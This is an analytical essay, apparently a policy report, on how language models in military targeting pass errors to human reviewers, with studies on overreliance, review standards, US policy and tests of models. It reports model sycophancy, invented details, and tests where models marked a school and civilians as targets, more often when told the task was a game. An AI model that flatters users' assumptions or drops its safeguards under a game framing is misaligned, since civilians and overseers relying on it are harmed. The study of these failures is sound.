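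Whether this was unreasonable depends on what participants could have known. They had only a blurred memory of the images, nobody told them whether their earlier answers were right, and a machine that "processes imagery" sounds good at such a task. A partner who was right nine times in ten would have disagreed with the students about four times in twelve. The robot disagreed six times, a difference few people would notice. The students with the gauges ignored plain evidence of error, but these experiments show only that people assume competence without evidence.

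The reversal rates are also far above the cadets' 8 percent, partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases of disagreement. The tasks differed too, since the cadets could look at the aircraft, while Holbrook's participants could not look at the symbol again. Officers who can open the satellite image are closer to the cadets, and those who see only a summary are closer to Holbrook's participants.

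### Experiments with language models

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and let some of them consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Those who could consult it did so more than half the time. In the first of three experiments, people with access to the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors.

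Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reported on an experiment with 359 participants in which those who consulted the chatbot followed its answers 92.7 percent of the time when they were right and 79.8 percent when they were wrong. They were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Some would have made the same mistake on their own, so the 15-point drop in accuracy is the safer measure of harm. The stakes were also low, and the puzzles came from a type of test on which quick intuition often misleads people.

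*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The doctors who received the flawed advice put the right diagnosis first in 76 percent of cases, compared with 91 percent for the others. The course did not make the doctors immune to flawed advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped because every participant had taken it.

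*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) similarly found that people who saw a model's two best candidate answers adopted its suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong.

Models have improved since ChatGPT-4o, and better models give staff fewer wrong answers to catch, but the remaining errors may be harder to notice. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when an aid's accuracy was consistently high than when it varied.

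### What fluent text may add

Computer vision can only mark a truck, but a language model can also explain why the truck matters, in the tone of a capable colleague. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that fluent and potentially persuasive text may worsen automation bias. Some evidence suggests that such text also gives people a false sense of understanding. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), research on office work with language models found that fluent help left people feeling they understood a great deal when they had learned the least.

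*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested how different parts of a model's answer affect human raters when the model is wrong. Seeing only the model's verdict did not make raters significantly worse than working alone, but seeing its evidence and reasoning as well roughly halved their odds of a correct answer. People may take reasons that sound complete as a sign that somebody has already done the checking.

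*From Text to Trust*, however, found that adding analysis written by a language model to an AI system's recommendations did not significantly change participants' accuracy or how far they relied on the recommendations. The participants were predicting people's incomes and whether offenders would commit another crime. Fluent text evidently doesn't increase reliance in every task. The danger of over-reliance is probably greatest where the text replaces a check the reader would otherwise have made.

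Language models can also be sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with what a user has said or seems to want to hear. This is partly because developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like to hear that they are right. An officer who types "confirm that the warehouse is still supplying the rocket crews" may get a more favourable answer than one who asks what the building is used for. The answer then looks like independent support for the officer's view, even though the officer's confirmation bias shaped the question.

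In a study by Holbrook and colleagues, participants' confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale when a robot agreed with them, even though it agreed at random. A language model inclined to agree with its users could have the same effect more often.

### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore machines that are right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. In 2003, by contrast, two accidents with Patriot missiles killed three people after an automated aid made identification errors. Horowitz and Kahn blame the accidents partly on an established practice of defaulting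 to the automated settings.

Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, occurring in about 45 percent of rounds for the public and 44 percent for the cadets. These figures look too high. The number of rounds behind them matches the total number of easy rounds with algorithmic advice, so they seem to include rounds in which a participant already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

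Aversion to the model's warnings is also a problem, and *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause it. Suppose a model flags forty buildings as possible homes or workshops, and staff find that thirty-eight of the warnings are wrong. They may well skip a correct one, such as a warning that a building is a carpenters' workshop. Telling staff to distrust the model could therefore prevent some wrong strikes and cause others.

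### Remedies that researchers have tested

In a further flight experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested four measures against automation bias. Explaining the two kinds of error and how people come to make them reduced errors of commission. Students who had that training obeyed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, against 3.8 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions did not significantly reduce these errors, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction or adding a second crew member to help watch. None of the four measures reduced errors of omission.

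Making people accountable has had mixed results. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect on pilots. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Shaw and Nave had more success with money and feedback. When participants earned 20 cents for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right, they rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers instead of 20 percent, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Targeting staff rarely get such feedback. An analyst does not learn within seconds that a building held civilians, and sometimes the mistake is never discovered.

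In *Human-AI Complementarity*, raters who saw the model's verdict and its confidence still did worse than unaided raters when the model was wrong. The cadets, however, did respond to a description of how much testing the adviser had undergone. A tool's record on similar buildings may therefore be more useful to an officer than a confidence percentage for one answer.

*Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link from each sentence of a summary to the report behind it would make checking easier than another paragraph of reasoning would. However, *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

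Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer also reduces overreliance, according to the same research summary in *Trusting the Tool*. However, everyone in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments decided first, and most still deferred to the machine. Another approach is to give people parts of a problem without showing them the model's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found no sign of overreliance with this method, but on questions the model got right, these participants were 25 points less accurate than those who saw its candidate answers.

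### From students to a targeting cell

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker evidence or none. A targeting cell, the staff who prepare and check targets, should be less prone to bias than most of these samples because its members know the work, do it every day and understand the consequences of a mistake.

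In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue images dropped a correct judgment in favour of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

The effort of checking a language model's output and a lack of time probably also increase the risk of automation bias in a targeting cell. To check one sentence, an analyst may have to open another system or request a document from another agency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI system's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. A busy staff also has less time to check each target.

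The size of the effect is very uncertain. Suppose a model is wrong about 50 targets in a list of 1,000, and one reviewer checks each target. Four of the errors would get past the reviewer at the cadets' rate of about 8 percent, and forty would at the rate for Shaw and Nave's chatbot users. Experienced officers who can easily see the evidence are probably closer to the lower rate, but that isn't a safe assumption for staff who work mainly from summaries.

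These estimates cover only wrong recommendations. The mistake that killed the carpenters began with an omission, and the evidence on omissions is thinner and more discouraging. The cadet experiment could not measure omissions, and the language-model experiments dealt mainly with wrong answers. In the flight simulator, anyone could still check the gauges on the screen. An analyst reading a summary that leaves out a report has no similar check and would have to search for a report that nobody had mentioned.

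## When human approval is a human decision

An officer can approve a strike on a warehouse without considering whether it holds rockets, and the approval still formally counts as much as any other. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, raised this problem before the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Mysyshyn said (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

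Formal approval means that someone with the authority to approve a strike has recorded a yes, even if only by clicking a button. In a real review, the person also examines the evidence for the target and would refuse if it were poor. Independent judgment further requires the person to reach a conclusion from the evidence without relying on the language model's conclusion.

Suppose a colleague adds last week's photograph of stacked chairs to the warehouse folder. An officer giving only formal approval still approves the strike, while an officer who reviews the folder sees the chairs and stops. Without the photograph, the reviewing officer may well approve the strike too, because the model's summary omits the informant's report that the rockets have gone. An officer exercising independent judgment would read the informant's original reports and could find the one the summary omitted.

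Requiring independent judgment on every target would cancel much of the software's benefit, since someone would have to do the reading it saved. A genuine review is a more realistic minimum.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to read the folder and ask about anything that looks wrong. Mysyshyn told the commission that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and questioned whether one person supervising several systems could spot a bad recommendation before it did harm.

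Time is of little use without the underlying evidence. An officer who has all afternoon but only the model's paragraph about the warehouse can verify little of what it says. The officer also needs the images with their dates, and the informant's own words.

Competence includes knowing how the tool fails as well as recognizing a rocket store from above. Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies military ethics, told the same hearing that a small change in the input to a statistical AI system can substantially change its output. Chapa wanted specialized training for people who work with targeting.

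The reviewer must also have the authority to stop a strike or send the folder back, and must not be punished for using it. Suppose approving a target takes one click, while refusing takes a page of explanation and a talk with a superior who wanted forty targets by noon. Reviewers will then refuse few targets, even though they are allowed to. The protection should cover refusals made in good faith but not careless ones, since people at the airfield can die if a real rocket store is left alone.

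Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that such pressures have severely weakened human review in both the United States and Israel. People can formally veto each target that AI proposes, but the incentives they face and the opacity of the software make real control unlikely. Küsters and Conradie rely more on journalism and legal commentary than on records of actual reviews, so their evidence supports the claim better as a warning than as a measurement of how much control reviewers have. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the September hearing that the speed of AI-assisted targeting can itself make it hard to establish whether anyone exercised meaningful discernment before a strike.

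### A thousand targets in a day

A hypothetical headquarters has 1,000 targets to review in a day, about the number of targets reported for the first day of the Iran campaign, and 20 reviewers on 12-hour shifts. Together they have 240 hours, or 14.4 minutes per target if one person reviews each. That time also has to cover every other task in the shift, including briefings, questions to other agencies and meals. If the rules require two reviewers per target, each reviewer has 7.2 minutes per target.

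In 14 minutes, a reviewer could notice that the picture of the warehouse is four months old but could hardly get a new one. If reading the original reports took half an hour per target, the headquarters would need 42 reviewers.

At 20 seconds per target, the entire list would take one person about 5.6 hours, or each of the 20 reviewers less than 17 minutes if they shared the work. A staff of this size would therefore have enough hours to check each target for longer. If it spent only 20 seconds on each, its commander would have assigned the reviewers other work or decided that a longer check was not worth making.

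### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024, +972 Magazine published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked during the war in Gaza with Lavender, a system that scores people as possible militants. They said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked before authorizing a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. One officer described handling dozens of targets a day and adding nothing but a stamp of approval. According to these accounts, the army did not require reviewers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had marked someone.

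The Israeli military rejected this description. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the definitions in international law and in the military's own rules.

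The military and the officers flatly disagree about what Lavender is. They may disagree less about the checks, because the military described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did. Six officers cannot show how every unit worked, but their accounts of their own side's conduct were similar and unflattering, and a written rule is weak evidence that busy staff followed it.

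If the officers are right, these checks were a formality. Confirming that a target is male catches an error only when the machine has marked a woman. A man who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone would pass. The officers said the army had approved Lavender's use after a manual check of several hundred names found it about 90 percent accurate. Küsters and Conradie cite a similar figure from Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar at Utrecht University. At that rate, about one in ten people marked would be marked wrongly.

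Fifty such checks take less than 17 minutes, so the number of targets alone cannot explain why that officer spent so little time on each. Other duties might explain it, or superiors might have decided that the machine's answer was good enough.

### When a quick approval is enough

A commander can sometimes approve a target responsibly in 20 seconds. If the target was prepared before the war, an analyst, an intelligence agency and a lawyer may already have spent days on it. A commander who reread all their material would probably review it less well than they did, and would have less time to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage.

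Not every target needs the same attention. In the illustrative headquarters, the reviewers could spend five minutes on each of 900 long-prepared targets and have 99 minutes for each of the other 100. That seems better than giving every target 14.4 minutes, and the Joint Chiefs take the same approach to vetting.

This defence of quick approval is sound if the earlier checks happened, concerned the particular target and are still current. It can fail in a case like the warehouse, which had a complete folder and was not on the no-strike list, so a busy staff might have put it among the 900 even though the armed group had moved out two months before.

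By the officers' account, the defence is even weaker for Lavender. Checking a sample of names can establish that the tool is right 90 percent of the time, but not which one in ten names is wrong. If analysts did examine each person independently, as the Israeli military says its rules require, a short final approval could have been reasonable. The dispute over the 20 seconds is therefore largely about what analysts did beforehand.

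Even a short check by the final approver can be useful if the screen shows who last examined the target, when, and against which original sources. In twenty seconds, for example, the approver can see that the newest photograph is four months old.

### What the policy phrases require

"Human in the loop" means that a person must act before a system's output leads to force. The term sets no standard for the quality of that person's decision, so formal approval is enough, even from an officer who approves 1,000 targets without opening any of their folders.

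"Meaningful human control" is a stricter standard. Campaigners brought the phrase into debates on autonomous weapons in the early 2010s, and governments still have no agreed definition. Most versions require a person to understand the situation and the system, and to have a real chance to intervene. For a target list, that means at least a real review. Küsters and Conradie contend that Western states should adopt such constraints only alongside international commitments that others can verify, because restraint by one side alone brings disadvantages without the corresponding benefits. That is doubtful for target review, since a force that bombs carpenters by mistake has also failed to hit the rockets it meant to destroy, whatever its enemy does.

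American policy uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service reads it as requiring broad human involvement in how, when, where and why a force uses a weapon, but not manual control. A person could study the area, decide to launch, and then let the weapon operate by itself. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) quote this reading in *The NDAA*. The phrase does not require the person to spend a particular amount of time on the decision or look at the original evidence, and much depends on who decides what is "appropriate".

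### Directive 3000.09 and software that only advises

The American phrase comes from Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the directive was meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The Pentagon last revised it in January 2023.

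Under the directive, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in operations. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days and give its reasons.

Stand-alone programs that only draw up target lists need no such approval, but the directive does cover advisory software that is part of a weapon. Its category of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that find, point out or rank targets for an operator to choose from. The directive therefore covers an air-defence battery that ranks approaching aircraft but not a chatbot that ranks warehouses for a headquarters, though an officer may defer to either ranking in the same way. The law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement apply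 in both cases, but according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI.

Maven makes the boundary harder to draw, since its users get advice and order strikes in the same interface. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which merges sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. That could bring senior review and testing to the tools that matter most to the warehouse. But the same language model might write both target folders and fuel reports, so a workable definition would have to depend on the task. Senior review would also be hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's aim of adopting new models within 30 days.

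The update that President Trump ordered in June, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, was due by 3 September. The memorandum also calls for a review every year. Oliverio still cited the 2023 version on 16 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new one.

### Proposals in Congress

US Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June. It would apply to any Pentagon "autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability". Commanders and operators would need to have "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, which the bill defines as an ability "to exercise informed human agency". They would have to understand the system's operational context, be able to supervise or stop its use of force, and ensure compliance with the law.

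Kelly's bill would provide much of what a reviewer needs. Operators would get rigorous training, regular tests of their skill at identifying targets manually, and information about a system's "decision logic". The system would have to keep records that could be examined later. Operators could report an unreliable system or a poor interface without fear of reprisal, though the bill does not expressly protect an officer who refuses a target. The bill also sets no minimum time for a review.

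The bill's effect on advisory software is uncertain. It defines ultimate human responsibility for weapon systems, and its design rules apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", so lawyers could dispute what it requires of a tool that writes summaries. The clearest gain would be a central register of incidents. Staff would have to report cases in which AI selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked the target. If a model listed the carpenters' workshop as a target and an officer caught the mistake, the Pentagon would still have a report to learn from.

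The Senate Armed Services Committee put substantial parts of Kelly's text into its draft of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traces most of the remaining language on autonomy to a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The draft keeps "ultimate human responsibility" and would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the measure as essentially a ban on using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The strictness of that ban depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted. The committee was much stricter about nuclear weapons and would forbid any use of AI in a decision to launch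 or detonate one.

The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It also gives the main testing job to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds, as Liang notes.

The House bill is less detailed. The committee version that Basumallik and colleagues examined would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy. The updated policy would have to "preserve existing human command responsibility" and include procedures to identify who authorizes, supervises and ends a use of force. This version expressly covers AI-enabled systems as well as autonomous ones. Knowing who approved a strike would help an inquiry find the right person to question. But a headquarters could meet that requirement by recording an officer's name beside each of 1,000 targets, even if the officer had looked at each one for only 20 seconds.

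Kelly's provision would effectively override Trump's rewrite of the directive if it became law, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The committee approved the wider bill 18 to 9. Kelly voted against it, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and the administration's lack of transparency.

The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. A 50–46 vote in the Senate failed to bring the committee's bill to the floor. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026) reported that by 18 September the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a common text. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources*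 page lists only the House bill and no agreed text, so the final act may contain the Senate's wording, the House's or neither.

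## How errors pass from analysis to action

A reviewer with enough time and full authority to refuse can still approve a mistaken strike, because the review starts from the information in the file. In most offices, a mistake in a summary wastes time or money, but in targeting it can lead to an attack on the wrong building. For this reason, *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) calls such errors operational as well as informational. The article also argues that language models will always make some errors, because they generate text by statistical inference and do not verify it.

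Six kinds of error can let a wrong target pass through the cycle. The data may be out of date, or a relevant record may never reach the analyst. A model may invent a detail or drop a caveat. Staff may count one source as several, and planners may build on a false premise. Intelligence staffs made nearly all of these errors before language models existed, but the models change how often the errors happen and how easy they are to notice.

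### Old data and missing records

Stale data was correct when somebody entered it. For example, a model may accurately summarize an old report of rockets in a warehouse that no longer holds any. Later readers tend to miss the problem because the entry has a proper citation and they all consult the same entry.

Outdated target data is a much older problem than language models. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that some American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Outdated data may also have led to the strike on the girls' school in Minab, according to an account of the preliminary Pentagon inquiry in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Language models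 complicate the problem because a summary generated today carries today's date, even if the newest fact in it is years old.

Sometimes the right information exists but never reaches the target folder. According to The Decoder, at least two American intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database, so an analyst can record a change in one of them without updating the target entry.

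Overlooking a relevant document is an old error, and language models have given it a new cause. Many tools first search a collection of documents and pass the model only the passages that best match the question. If an analyst asks about rockets at the warehouse, the search may skip an informant's report that "the men took everything to the quarry", because it mentions neither rockets nor the warehouse. The model then writes a fluent answer without the report, and the people who rely on that answer can't tell from it that anything was left out.

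### Invented details

Suppose an analyst tells a model to fill in a folder on a warehouse, and the form has a space for the number of guards. None of the reports gives a number, but the model writes "six". Researchers call this a hallucination. A reviewer may well accept the figure, because a number that precise looks like the result of a count.

Language models have changed fabrication more than any other kind of error. Human analysts also misremember things and occasionally make them up, but an analyst who invents a guard count usually knows it and risks a career. A model can state an invented count in the same tone as the facts around it.

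How often models hallucinate depends heavily on the question. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, an April 2025 benchmark on which leading models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions and invented answers about nonexistent things up to 94 percent of the time. Developers have since replaced those models, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones. The questions also test recall, and summarizing thirty reports that an analyst has supplied is probably easier.

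*PhantomBench* (2026) tested openly available models on concepts that do not exist. Llama 3.1 8B invented an answer 7.3 percent of the time and Gemma 3 did so 73.3 percent of the time. Across the models, the rate was 33.4 percent for questions about what a concept meant and 16.2 percent for questions about whether it existed. An officer who asks what the rocket unit at the warehouse does therefore runs a greater risk of getting an invented answer than one who asks whether there is a unit there. The models that most often declined to answer about imaginary concepts also tended to decline more often about real ones.

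Newer models have not improved on every such test. When programmers ask for help, models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that the share of nonexistent packages among those they mentioned ranged from 3.63 percent (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 5.02 percent (GPT-5.4-mini). The best model in a comparable 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59 percent. Stronger models than these five have come out since. If a model invented 4 percent of the details in a target folder, a folder with 25 details would contain one invented detail on average, though the error rate for software packages is an imperfect guide to the rate for details such as guard counts.

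### Lost caveats

An informant reports crates that might have held rockets. The first summary says the crates probably held rockets, and the briefing slide says the building stores rockets. The summary and the slide both cite the informant's report, so a reviewer who checks only that the report exists, without comparing the wording, will find nothing wrong.

People overstated uncertain findings long before computers helped them do it. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that media outlets inflate around 30 percent of the scientific findings they report. The paper then tests whether language models preserve a sentence's certainty when they rewrite it. In one example, a radiologist wrote that lung disease was one possible explanation for a feature on an X-ray, and a model's paraphrase attributed the feature to lung disease.

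The five models in the study changed the certainty of 30 to 49 percent of sentences on average, and most were 1.5 to 2 times more likely to raise it than to lower it. Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse in the medical texts, where Claude Haiku 4.5 had increased the certainty of 20 percent of the examples after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. This result may matter more than the averages because text about a target also passes through several versions before it reaches a commander. Instructions to preserve certainty reduced the distortion but did not remove it. Most of the models were small, and another language model scored the results, although its judgments matched the human consensus better than the average individual rater's did.

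Summaries can also make a claim broader. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for summaries that dropped quantities, moved findings from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. In the warehouse case, changes like these would turn "an informant saw crates there in May" into "the building stores rockets" and then into "strike the building".

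Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 70B and DeepSeek overgeneralized in 26 to 73 percent of cases, while the rate for Claude models never exceeded 20 percent. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries of medical articles than in experts' summaries of the same articles. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made them overgeneralize more.

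Those tests ended in March 2025, and later models have since replaced all ten that were tested, so the finding that newer models did worse than older ones may no longer hold. The broader problem persists, though, since Belem and colleagues found a similar tendency in models from 2026. The two studies disagree about whether it helps to set models to give their most predictable output. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer overgeneralizations with this setting, but Belem and colleagues found that a nearly identical one increased the distortion of certainty.

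An AI system can wrongly extend a judgment about one object to its whole class. In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, Viveros Álvarez (2024) warned that if fighters misuse a single ambulance, a system could start treating all ambulances as legitimate targets.

### One source counted as several

Agreement between sources is good evidence only if the sources are independent. Suppose an old database entry lists a warehouse as a rocket store. An analyst repeats it in a report, an allied service repeats the analyst, and a language model writes a summary from the database. The three resulting documents agree, but they all rely on the same entry.

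Suppose four out of five sites of this type are military, so the odds before any reports arrive are 4 to 1. Suppose also that each report is five times as likely to appear if the site is military as if it is not, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 5. Each independent report multiplies the odds by this ratio, so three of them raise the odds to 4 × 5 × 5 × 5, or 500 to 1.

If all three reports repeat one old entry, only the entry counts as evidence. The copies would appear whether the entry was right or wrong, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds are therefore 4 × 5 = 20 to 1.

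| Independent reports | Odds that the site is military | Wrong targets per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1 | 200 |
| One | 20 to 1 | about 48 |
| Two | 100 to 1 | about 10 |
| Three | 500 to 1 | about 2 |

Staff who mistake copies of a report for independent confirmation will expect about 2 wrong targets in 1,000 and get about 48. They could not detect the higher error rate from any single folder, because the reports in it all match.

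Intelligence services have long called this problem circular reporting. When people copied one another, they often copied the wording too, so a shared phrase or spelling mistake could reveal the copying. A language model that rewrites each version removes that clue. Platforms like Maven also put many sources on one map, which helps an analyst see that they agree but does not by itself show whether they share an origin.

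### Plans built on a false premise

Once it seems certain that the warehouse holds rockets, staff stop questioning this and start asking how to destroy the building. An officer then asks the model for a plan to strike "the rocket store", a request that assumes the identification is correct. The model can recommend a munition, a direction of attack and a time of day that would suit a rocket store, even if the building is not one.

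*HalluScore* (2026) tested models on Arabic questions that its designers expected to cause errors. Questions with a false premise caused errors in every model, while plain factual questions caused the fewest. Claude Sonnet gave factually wrong answers to about 36 percent of the questions, and GPT-o3 to more than 80 percent. The designers chose difficult questions, so these rates would overstate the errors in everyday work, but the difference between question types is relevant to anyone who asks a model for a plan.

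Later specialists may miss a false premise, such as a misidentified building, because each checks something else. The weapons specialist works out whether the bomb will break through brick walls, and the aircrew studies the route. Staffs could carefully plan a strike on the wrong building before language models existed, but with a model they can finish the plan within minutes, perhaps before anyone has reopened the original reports. The plan's detail can then make the building's identity seem settled.

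### How many errors reviewers let through

In a second illustration, 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, close to the 48 per 1,000 in the earlier one. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of the errors let 10 through, and reviewers who catch 40 percent let 30 through.

Weaker review can cancel the gains from a better model. If a model proposes 1,000 targets, 5 percent of them wrong, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, 10 wrong targets get through. If a new model halved the error rate to 2.5 percent, but reviewers trusted it and caught only 40 percent of the errors, 15 would get through.

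A second reviewer who also catches 80 percent would cut the 10 remaining errors to 2, but only if the two reviewers tend to miss different errors. If both read the same summary and neither opens the originals, they will probably miss the same ones, and the number could stay near 10. Catch rates also vary with the type of error. Reviewers will probably catch an impossible map coordinate more often than an error repeated in three matching reports.

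### Tests of simulated targeting

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested whether models choose unlawful targets even when the facts are clear. The study ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, copies of one model played six countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30. The menu included 15 strikes, five of them on civilian places such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

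LLaMA-3.1 chose at least one civilian target in 66.7 percent of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third, and Gemini-2.5 in 16.7 percent. But the models avoided civilian targets most of the time. Each run allowed up to 252 choices, and LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per run, or about 1.4 percent of the choices, compared with the 42 that picking at random would have produced. Even so, some models bombed places that the menu plainly identified as civilian.

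In the simulated crises, strikes on civilian places or on facilities with both civilian and military uses caused an estimated 16.5 civilian casualties on average in the early turns and 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall acknowledges that a menu on which about half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression, and the study has no human players for comparison. The estimates are also imprecise. Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90 civilian strikes per run, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.11 to 1.69. Newer models have superseded all three, so the study is better evidence that models differ than of how any current model would behave.

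On 17 November, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, published tests of much newer models in *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026). *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of the models identified targets immediately, and almost all did so when the researchers told them it was for a game. In drone images, most of them synthetic, models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers.

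Another test used real satellite images of Minab from before the strike, in which the school stands beside a military complex. According to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 percent of trials, and in 72 percent when the researchers presented the task as a game, a difference of one trial out of the 32 in each condition. Three OpenAI models never marked the school without the game framing, but with it GPT-6 Astra did so in 28 percent of trials, GPT-6 Luna in 34 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol in 41 percent. Anthropic told TechCrunch in response that its rules forbid such uses and that more safeguards were on the way.

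The tests mainly measured whether models would cooperate. The OpenAI models may have marked no schools because they refused the task, not because they read the images better. Vals AI did not set out to measure how accurately the models pick targets, whether their choices would be lawful, or how they would perform within the American military's procedures. Still, no later generation of models has made these results outdated, and they show that a current model can repeatedly mark a school as a military target.

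The reports of the Minab test in EconoTimes, Terrill's article and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) all draw on Vals AI, so a person who read all three would still have only one source.

Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, argue that testing a model alone reveals little about how a headquarters will perform when using it. They want the model tested together with the data, the screens, the staff, the chain of command and the pace of work. Their argument seems right for most of the six errors. Even a model that summarizes perfectly would pass on an outdated entry, and a mediocre one might do little harm if analysts routinely read the original sources.

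### Using models to catch errors

Language models can also find errors that busy people miss. A model could compare the warehouse folder with every recent report from the town, look for signs of a furniture business, and list the documents that share an origin. Some targeting experts hope for automated checks of this kind. The Decoder reports a suggestion to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person.

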